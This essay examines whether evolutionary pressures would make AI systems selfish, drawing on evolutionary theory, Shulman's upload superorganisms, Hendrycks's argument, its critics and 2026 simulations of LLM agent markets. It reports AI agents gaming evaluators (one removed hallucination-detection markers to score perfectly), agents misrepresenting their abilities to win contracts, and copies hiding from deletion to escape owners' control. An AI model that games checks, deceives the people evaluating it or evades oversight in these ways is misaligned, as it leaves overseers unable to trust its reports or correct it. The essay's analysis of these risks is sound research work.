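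Harris then proves that average fitness climbs to the highest level the programs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever produces more copies like itself. The population then never loses a good design, because locked copies of fitter ancestors outcompete any descendants that are less fit. Eventually almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves.

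A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor no worse than itself. This guarantees long-run growth of at least η times the maximum, so if η is 10 per cent, only a tenth of the maximum is guaranteed. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking cannot prevent large numbers of useless programs from reappearing.

An old version of a program is easy to store but much harder to keep equally fit, because fitness depends on the program's rivals and on what people want. An exact copy of a leading program from ten years ago would attract little computing power today. The model also leaves out communication and strategic behaviour between lineages, and programs that combine code from several ancestors. The theorem therefore describes a fairly stable world in which lineages mostly do not respond to each other.

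Harris also asks what happens if humans give a program computing power partly because it is useful and partly because it deceives them about its usefulness. Under the same locking condition, if the two contributions add up and successors inherit them independently, evolution maximises both. But if deceptive programs had to give up some real ability, or if evaluators caught them and cut off their resources, the best reachable design might contain little deception. The result holds whether or not programs intend to deceive, as long as misleading the evaluators brings in resources. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

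### How fast redesign works, and towards what

Refusing all redesign is possible, but it is a disadvantage when conditions change. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate the size of this disadvantage in a model in which each individual must choose between two actions. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise action *b* succeeds. Only individuals who choose correctly have offspring. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage whose members all choose action *a* dies out the first time action *b* is correct.

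If a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses a, its expected logarithmic growth is highest when *f* = *p*. The growth it loses at any other value, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure in information theory of how far apart they are. With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5 it is about 0.19. Each generation, a lineage that splits evenly then typically multiplies by a factor 17 or 18 per cent smaller than one that splits 80 to 20, so after ten generations it is about a seventh of the other's size.

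Lo and Zhao next suppose that *p* suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest still follow the old pattern. They compare three ways of adapting:

- In Darwinian evolution behaviour stays fixed, and the better-adapted lineage gradually replaces the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution the maladapted lineage also learns, closing 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation, and passes on what it has learned.
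- In agent-directed evolution it first generates variants of itself, each of which closes up to half the gap, and keeps the best one before learning as before.

Reducing growth regret to 1 per cent of its initial level takes about 145 generations in the Darwinian case and 22 in the Lamarckian. The agent-directed case takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Only the Darwinian process slows much when better-adapted individuals are rarer. If they were a hundred times rarer, it would need nearly 60 more generations. If there were none, it would never succeed, because the model has no mutation.

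In this example, learning ranks above selection in the long run only if it closes at least 8 per cent of the gap per generation. Part of the ranking also follows directly from the set-up, since agent-directed evolution is Lamarckian evolution with an extra step that always helps. The size of the differences is more informative than their order. A lineage that copied itself perfectly and never changed would keep its regret of 0.081 per generation. After 100 generations, it would typically be about 3,300 times smaller than a lineage that began at the same size but suited the new conditions from the start. Machines that do not evolve can therefore hold their position only if conditions stay much the same or no better-adapted rival is present.

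Fast adaptation is useful only if it goes in the right direction, which it always does in the model so far. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.7. The lineage approaches 0.7 as quickly as it would have approached 0.6, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. The lineage keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret settles at about 0.023 per generation.

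Natural selection can still correct the mistake, because it depends on actual offspring, not the evaluator's opinion. But some lineage must have kept the right behaviour, and smaller errors take longer to correct. If one individual in 10,000 has kept it, its lineage would need roughly 400 generations to reach half the population. Lo and Zhao give a real case of a wrong target from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent was supposed to stop inventing results from tools it had never used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluators used to detect invented results.

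## What selfishness means for genes, organisms and identical copies

The fourth claim in the argument is that the types that spread best are selfish. People call genes, organisms and minds selfish, and they mean something different each time:

- A gene is selfish if it is common because it is good at spreading.
- An organism behaves selfishly if it raises its own reproduction at a cost to others.
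- A mind is selfish if it cares only about itself.

The first sense comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. A gene in his sense doesn't have to be made of DNA. A stretch of a machine's description would also count if it passes to the machine's copies and affects how many of them there are.

A selfish gene can make an organism unselfish. Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, gives the example of a gene that makes a worker bee sting in defence of her queen and die. The gene spreads through the bee's sacrifice because the queen survives to lay more eggs that carry it.

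A selfish gene doesn't imply a selfish mind either. Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, points out that genes for maternal care tend to survive in the infants that mothers look after, while genes for neglect tend to die with the infants that carry them. That explains why maternal care is common, but a mother may still be entirely devoted to her child, with no hidden aim of looking after her genes.

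Organisms can also behave altruistically or selfishly without a matching motive. Dawkins would call an oak tree altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less, although an oak has no motives. A robin that drives others off its territory may cause them to starve, but it doesn't know it is taking more than its share.

The robin comes from the philosopher Mary Midgley, Dawkins's best-known critic. In *Gene-juggling* (1979), she objected that genes can't be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". She accepted that a metaphor can become a scientific model, but only after its author has removed the misleading parts. The misleading part of this metaphor is conscious motive, and she argued that without it, selfish genes give us no reason to conclude that people are selfish.

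Dawkins replied that biologists define selfishness by its effects on survival, and that he doubted human emotions were fundamentally selfish. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her tone but kept her objection. She thought a technical sense should narrow a word's ordinary meaning, and that the biologists' sense of "selfish" fell entirely outside it. She suggested "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead.

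Dawkins was entitled to his definition, and he did not draw the conclusion that Midgley attributed to him. But she was right that the word "selfish" makes a bad inference easy, and it is tempting to make the same inference about machines. In Dawkins's sense, selfish genes produce any trait that natural selection has made common, including kindness, so the fourth claim has to be about behaviour.

### How natural selection produces cooperation

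Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another organism's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains why the evolution of such behaviour is puzzling. A monkey that never gives alarm calls still hears the others' warnings and doesn't draw predators' attention to itself, so it should leave more offspring than the monkeys that call.

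In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton found a condition under which altruism can spread anyway:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the expected number of offspring the altruist loses, and *b* is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose an animal that gives away food has one fewer offspring on average, and the recipient has three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the giver loses, so a gene for sharing spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is 0.375 and the gene declines.

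*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* estimates the terms of Hamilton's rule for birds that help to raise another pair's chicks. Each helper adds about 0.29 surviving males to the population, and its relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so *rb* is about 0.047. Helping also lowers the helper's own chance of survival by 23 percentage points, a cost of 0.029 on the same scale. *rb* is larger than this cost, as the rule requires. The result illustrates the rule more than it tests it, because the birds were already helping when the research began. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* notes that the result of such a comparison depends on how researchers define costs and benefits.

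*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) avoided both problems by using simulated robots, whose costs and benefits the researchers could set. Groups of eight robots pushed food items towards a white wall. Each robot had 33 "genes", which determined how it moved and whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. The researchers bred the robots for 500 generations at five levels of relatedness (*r*) and five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), with 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and rare whenever it was smaller.

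At the highest level of relatedness, all eight robots in a group were clones. The robots could not recognise their relatives or remember past encounters, so altruism needed no intelligence. The researchers did the copying, not the robots, but the experiment still shows that Hamilton's rule can apply to machines.

Altruism can also evolve without family ties, as long as altruists help other altruists more often than they would by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Two altruists have 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals have 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one has 20 and the altruist has none. If pairs form at random, selfish individuals always have more offspring on average.

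Now suppose altruists are rare, and each individual has a probability *r* of meeting its own type and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Altruists then have 11*r* offspring on average, and selfish individuals have about 5. Altruism spreads if *r* is greater than 5/11, or about 45 per cent. *The inclusive fitness controversy* mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms as one way to get such pairings without kinship. A greenbeard gene gives its carriers a recognisable sign and makes them help others with that sign. Programs that could inspect each other's code might also recognise and help their own type.

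Unrelated individuals can also cooperate by returning favours, which biologists call reciprocity. A vampire bat may starve if it goes without food for more than a couple of days. Bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for hungry ones, especially close associates and bats that have recently shared with them. Sharing blood probably benefits the giver over its lifetime, so it isn't altruism in the strict sense. Reciprocity usually requires the same individuals to meet repeatedly and recognise each other.

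### Policing, and cooperation between species

Mutation produces cheats even in a group of clones. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) collects examples of how organisms suppress them. The cells of an animal's body descend from a single cell and normally cooperate. A cell that mutates and divides without limit can become a cancer, so cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves. Elephants have several copies of a gene involved in this response, while humans have one. Elephants die of cancer less often than humans do, despite having far more cells that could become cancerous.

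Honeybee colonies depend on policing for a different reason. A queen mates with tens of males, so many of her workers are only half-sisters. Workers could lay their own eggs, but they stop each other. Some worker lineages escape this policing, and their colonies can collapse. According to *The evolution of competition and policing*, theory and wasp data both indicate that policing is strongest where relatedness is lowest.

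Altruism between species is much rarer, because an animal that helps another species isn't helping relatives that might carry the same gene for helping. Cooperation between species therefore usually depends on a benefit in return. Large reef fish let small cleaner fish eat the parasites in their mouths, and a large fish attacked by a predator may let the cleaner leave before fleeing. Dawkins's explanation is that cleaners stay in one place and large fish return to the same cleaner, so a fish that ate its cleaner would lose the service. He doesn't assume that the fish remembers favours or calculates.

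Sanctions also help maintain cooperation. If a wasp lays eggs in a fig without pollinating it, the tree can drop the fruit with the larvae inside. The general condition, as Denison and Muller state in *Maintaining Cooperation*, is that individuals that fail to cooperate must leave fewer descendants on average than those that cooperate.

Humans and machines are in a similar position. They share no inherited description, so kin selection would not favour machines that help people, which matters for Hendrycks's argument about AI. A return benefit could still favour such machines, for instance if people ran more copies of the helpful ones. The fig tree can punish a wasp only because the wasp needs figs, and people's influence over machines would likewise depend on what the machines still needed from people.

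### Shulman's superorganisms

Exact copies of a machine have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. If a machine destroys itself to save two copies that would otherwise have been destroyed, its lineage ends up one machine larger than it would have been. Selection can therefore favour complete self-sacrifice within a lineage, as long as that lineage competes with others.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to uploads. He predicted that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members act for the group and will sacrifice themselves for it. He expected superorganisms to have several advantages over uploads that care about their own survival.

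Uploads that wanted to survive would try to escape deletion, but those in a superorganism would be willing to accept it. The superorganism could therefore save an upload at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it became tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks of less than an hour.

Training would also improve. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also experiment with changes to the brain software, though most would probably cause mental illness or impairment.

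Copies of one saved upload can also trust one another more easily, because they start with the same loyalties and testing a few thoroughly reveals what the others are like. Members could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had time to change. If one unusually skilled upload copied itself without limit, wages for its skill would collapse. A superorganism could limit its own copying and use the profits for more experiments, without relying on patents or copyright.

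All this depends on uploads that accept their own deletion. Shulman thought some people already held views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before carried on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make her copies care about each other.

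Competition must also be intense. If uploads earned barely enough to pay for their computers, a lineage with a modest advantage could outbid the others for hardware. Shulman expected a country that banned superorganisms to fall behind countries that allowed them, because he assumed economies might double within weeks. He thought only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent superorganisms from becoming predominant.

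Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), the announcement of a talk by Shulman, describes the same pressures on intelligent software in general, not just uploads. Other software might meet the first condition more easily than uploads, since it need not start with a human fear of death. If a program's goal is some result in the world, a copy that will pursue the same result is a good replacement.

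### War and government by copies

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism would replace its lost members in only 3.3 doublings, using hardware built with the spoils of war. Threats that deter humans therefore might not deter a superorganism. Retaliation that destroyed its factories and stored copies would be a more serious threat.

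A state could also staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one well-tested official, perhaps one for every other resident, and regularly replace them with fresh copies. Shulman points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

Rival states could use copies to enforce treaties. Each state would contribute members to joint inspection teams, which could report violations through short public messages. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved version would let them search a country without carrying its secrets home. Shulman thought such arrangements might grow into a singleton. Superorganisms would then make endless competition less likely, but would also make it easier for a government with terrible values to rule the world.

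### Where unity could fail

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a superorganism can maintain shared values without significant losses. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single version loses much of this learning. The copy that does best on average may also be worse at every job than a specialist. A group therefore has to compromise between resetting its copies to keep them loyal and preserving their experience.

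Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains at lower cost. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for computing. He adds that firms and teams share values more than nations do, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would grow to include a whole civilisation, but weaker reasons to doubt that smaller ones would form. Hanson accepts that many workers copied from one highly trained upload could coordinate somewhat more easily.

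Identical programs can have conflicting goals. If two copies each have the goal "keep me running" and only one computer is left, they are rivals, because "me" refers to a different program in each case. They would not be rivals if each had the goal "keep at least one of us running". Selection over many generations could favour lineages with this shared goal, but a lineage might start with the selfish one.

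Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how language models treat players like themselves. They had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even when told the other player was 100 per cent similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100 per cent.

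The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a player who reasons this way should cooperate when the score is above 5/11. Rare altruists begin to spread at the same threshold, but through selection over generations instead of reasoning within a single game.

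Cooperation of this sort can be easy to exploit. Two of the models responded even to random similarity scores, so a rival might gain their help by pretending to be similar, much as a cuckoo benefits from birds that feed any chick in their nest. Kundu and colleagues also note that exact copies are rare. To qualify, two AI agents would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions.

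Cheats also endanger a lineage of copies. A copy that changed slightly and avoided deletion could gain computing power at the others' expense, as a cancer cell grows at the body's expense. Error correction would make accidental changes rare, but copies also change as they learn. A superorganism made of copies would therefore need ways to suppress cheats, as bodies do.

This harmony within a lineage does not extend to outsiders. Under Hamilton's rule, a machine has good reason to die for its copies but none to help a stranger who can offer nothing in return. In Shulman's war, the attack is attractive because the members are indifferent to their own deaths. A machine's readiness to sacrifice itself is therefore poor evidence that its lineage would treat humans well.

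If a machine civilisation became selfish, the selfish unit would most likely be a lineage of copies that stay similar and police each other. If the copies diverged too far, the unit would shrink to a branch of the lineage or a single machine. If policing failed, the unit could be as small as a piece of code, like the parasites in Tierra. At any of these sizes, "selfish" would describe how the unit behaves, and the individual machines might not care about themselves at all.

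## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Companies already decide which AI systems to copy, improve or abandon. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough for natural selection to act on them, and that it will favour the selfish ones. The argument has five premises:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
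3. Some kinds of system will spread further than others.
4. Competition between companies and between armies will largely determine which kinds spread, because it weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise apply.
5. Under that competition, selfish systems will spread further than systems that put people first.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

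The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and they are easy to accept. Customers want AI for different jobs, so developers will build different systems. Even a developer who trains a new system from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before, and rivals imitate whatever sells. The argument therefore applies even while people, rather than the machines themselves, do all the copying.

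To support the fourth premise, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has run its advertising for a year without trouble. The managers stop checking its work and give it vaguer instructions. Later they give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody fully understands how the neural networks that succeeded such programs reach their decisions. Developers have thus given up transparency for performance, but this is weaker evidence that they would give up obedience, because customers would notice its loss much sooner.

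The fifth premise rests partly on the argument that an AI with more options should do at least as well as one with fewer. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more. But customers who could tell the two apart might trust only the law-abiding AI with access to their money, in which case it would have more options.

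Some other traits would help an AI spread whether or not it wanted to. A system so tied into a company's daily work that stopping it would be costly is more likely to be running in five years than one that is easy to switch off.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. Two of the paper's examples are animals that act without malice. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. A male lion kills a rival's cubs so that their mother will mate again sooner. Hendrycks also calls an AI selfish if it takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) even includes an AI that helps people develop more intelligent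 systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people lose some control as a result.

Under such a broad definition, the fifth premise is easy to defend, because almost any successful automation counts as selfish, even a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper. But showing that AI systems are selfish in this sense does little to show that they are dangerous. Hendrycks also restates the conclusion as a claim that influential AI systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which doesn't follow from the fact that they replace workers. To support a conclusion about danger, the fifth premise has to hold for more specific traits, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and taking resources that people need.

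Hendrycks expects the usual sources of cooperation to fail between AI and people. Kin selection doesn't help, because the two are not related. The paper states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the error doesn't affect this point. Exchanging favours works only while people have something to offer, and Hendrycks thinks a far more capable AI would gain as little from people as people gain from ravens. This is not yet the case, since AI systems still need people for chips, electricity and customers. He also doesn't count on intelligent systems becoming moral. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems act on them, which people often fail to do even when they know what is right.

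The paper proposes overlapping remedies because Hendrycks thinks each has weaknesses that the others might cover. One is to train AI systems on better objectives. A system could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, so that it does not take any one theory to extremes. But a system can pass its tests and behave differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software reduced emissions only during inspections. Hendrycks therefore also wants tools for examining an AI's beliefs and plans, and an internal restraint resembling a conscience. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a system that believed its own flattering account of itself, as people can. In one survey, 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The remaining remedies are institutional, including regulation and coalitions of AI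 systems that keep other AI systems in check.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered no model and that humans do the selecting. Later work has partly answered the first complaint with models, but their results differ. Deception can spread in Harris's model, while helping humans can spread in one of Lo and Zhao's. The second complaint is more serious, and two philosophers have since developed it at length.

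### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that natural selection comes in degrees. A population can be close to the textbook case in some respects and far from it in others, so he placed populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich use these four:

- how accurately individuals copy themselves
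- whether some parts of an individual specialise in reproduction, as eggs and sperm do
- whether small changes in design usually make only small differences to success (a "smooth" fitness landscape)
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck or location

Evolutionary processes also differ in how traits are inherited and in whether intelligent agents direct the process. Traits can pass from a few parents to their offspring or spread between unrelated lines. Agents can design the variants, choose among them, or do both. In the textbook case, copying is accurate but imperfect, most changes are small, offspring inherit from their parents, and nobody directs the process.

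The table compares three populations on these dimensions. Boudry and Friederich do not score the cases individually, so some entries are inferences from how the systems work.

| | Dogs | Computer viruses | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with some mutation | Usually exact | Usually exact |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Programmers | Mostly developers, in large steps |
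| Specialised reproduction | Eggs and sperm | None | None |
| Effect of small random changes | Usually small | Usually fatal | Varies |
| Inheritance | Two parents | One earlier copy | Many sources, including rivals |
| Reason for success | Traits that breeders want | Weak points in computers, and luck | Performance, price and the owner's resources |
| Control of copying | Breeders | Nobody, after release | Companies |

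Current AI is far from a textbook case of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection, partly because developers borrow so freely from each other that separate lineages hardly exist. That borrowing is a poor reason for comfort on its own, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But his prediction of selfishness relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. In his appendix, he sets aside the distinction between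 natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated because people decided which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other models. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and predictions based on wild animals would start to apply.

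Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping full control of which ones it copied. The comparison with dogs therefore supports only the conclusion that the outcome depends on what the breeders want and whether they can recognise it.

### Helpfulness or the appearance of it

Faults in an AI system may be harder to notice than faults in a dog, whose owner knows at once if it bites. Someone who asks an AI system for legal advice, for example, can judge whether the answer is clear more easily than whether it is right. Hendrycks therefore expects systems that merely appear useful to spread, and he expects training to contribute when people reward whatever they believe to be true.

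A small model shows when appearances are enough. Suppose a program that cuts corners leaves a fraction *g* more copies per generation than an honest one, because it is cheaper or more impressive. Customers check each program with probability *q* per generation. A check exposes the fault with probability *k*, and customers delete any program they expose. The type that cuts corners then spreads if (1 + *g*)(1 − *kq*) is greater than 1, or equivalently if

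*kq* < *g* / (1 + *g*)

With an advantage of 5 per cent, the right-hand side is about 4.8 per cent. If a check always exposes the fault, customers can stop the spread by checking one program in 20. If a check exposes it only one time in ten, they have to check nearly half. If the advantage is 50 per cent and checks succeed one time in ten, the dishonest type would gain 35 per cent on the honest one each generation even if customers checked every program. The market can therefore favour either type, depending on the size of the advantage and how hard the faults are to detect.

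Boudry and Friederich use aviation, where faults don't stay hidden, to argue that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, which revealed serious security failures, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and its own engineers understand it so poorly. They answer that breeders succeeded without any knowledge of genetics. But those breeders also made mistakes they couldn't foresee, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

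In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) evolved populations of AI agents under two payment rules. The 20 agents in each population all ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

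In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word fragment produced by a language model). The two rules were about equally harsh at the start. An average agent got 37 per cent of its answers right and used about 310 tokens, so in either market it lost roughly 210 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral version in which they removed two agents at random each round.

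| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fines produced prompts that told agents to work step by step and check their calculations, while the charge for tokens produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell under the token charge, although nothing in that market penalised it directly, because agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Selection against token use therefore also reduced accuracy. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with fitness, whether or not anyone intended it. Random rewriting is unlikely to explain the fall, since accuracy tended to rise in the neutral version.

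The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were never told the payment rule, so none of them could have been scheming. The token market still filled up with agents that kept their own costs down and were useless to the customer. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this with selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

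The token market is an extreme case, because no real customer would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. It resembles work that nobody checks. The other market shows that the same procedure can breed careful agents when someone penalises errors. Both markets were fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard, because the researchers made the rules and did all the copying, but this control over reproduction did not prevent a bad result in the token market, where the rule was bad.

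Pilgrim and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which agents adapted under competition. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to win an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased too. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving, in which the better half survived each of ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o, so the outcome can also depend on the starting model. Only this last experiment involved selection among agents, as those in the other two changed through redesign or training.

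Boudry and Friederich object that the argument from deception risks being circular. An AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They would count the process as Darwinian only if deceit built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they see no convincing reason to expect that. Their objection is stronger against the claim that selection creates scheming AIs than against the claim that it makes them common. A deceptive habit could arise in a single step, through training or by accident, and then spread because customers kept copying the program that had it. How the first dishonest program arose makes no difference in the model of checking.

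### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where that control erodes and selection happens in the open environment. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation even among simple programs, as happened in Tierra.

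Like Farmer and Belin, they expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms, because it can inherit what earlier versions learned and redesign itself. They also think it could be dangerous long before it is highly intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Because AI and people use some of the same resources, the three authors expect any efficient self-replicating system to eventually divert some that people need.

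Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they find little reassurance in domestication. Farmers bred animals for meat, milk or wool, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive them and escape. The token market shows how selecting for one trait can unintentionally change another. It is still uncertain whether intelligence and controllability are linked in this way. Developers can also select for both, as breeders of working dogs select for cleverness and obedience, but only if they can measure obedience in a system that might recognise the test.

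They add that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, 100 of them can hide, and the owners delete 99.9 per cent of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies survive along with the 100 that hid, raising the share that can hide from 0.01 per cent to 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the owners repeat the deletion, 99 per cent of the remaining copies can hide. But this requires the survivors to multiply by themselves. If only the owners can make new copies, the 100 hidden programs remain 100. The comparison with antibiotics therefore fits the ecosystem scenario much better than the breeder scenario, unless owners copy the hidden fault without noticing.

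Boudry answered in PNAS with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), which he describes as a condensed version of the arguments in his longer essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral. He points out that many of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's examples, such as evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, are domesticated, since people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he takes the evolutionary danger seriously and finds it strange that people who worry about AI give it so little attention, but he thinks the three overstate how close it is.

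A comment on Boudry's newsletter points out that computer viruses and worms have spread since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. This is evidence that defenders can keep up with simple self-copying programs. But most computer viruses don't evolve by themselves, so their failure is weak evidence about programs that could.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues defend the claim that breeding can go wrong even when humans are in control. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and behaviour in tests may not reveal rare, catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, for example, 100,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and customers who gave the system a billion tasks would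 see about a thousand. This is a good reason to distrust testing, but it applies to any complicated product. It supports an argument about evolution only if selection makes such failures more common, for example because they occur alongside a trait customers like.

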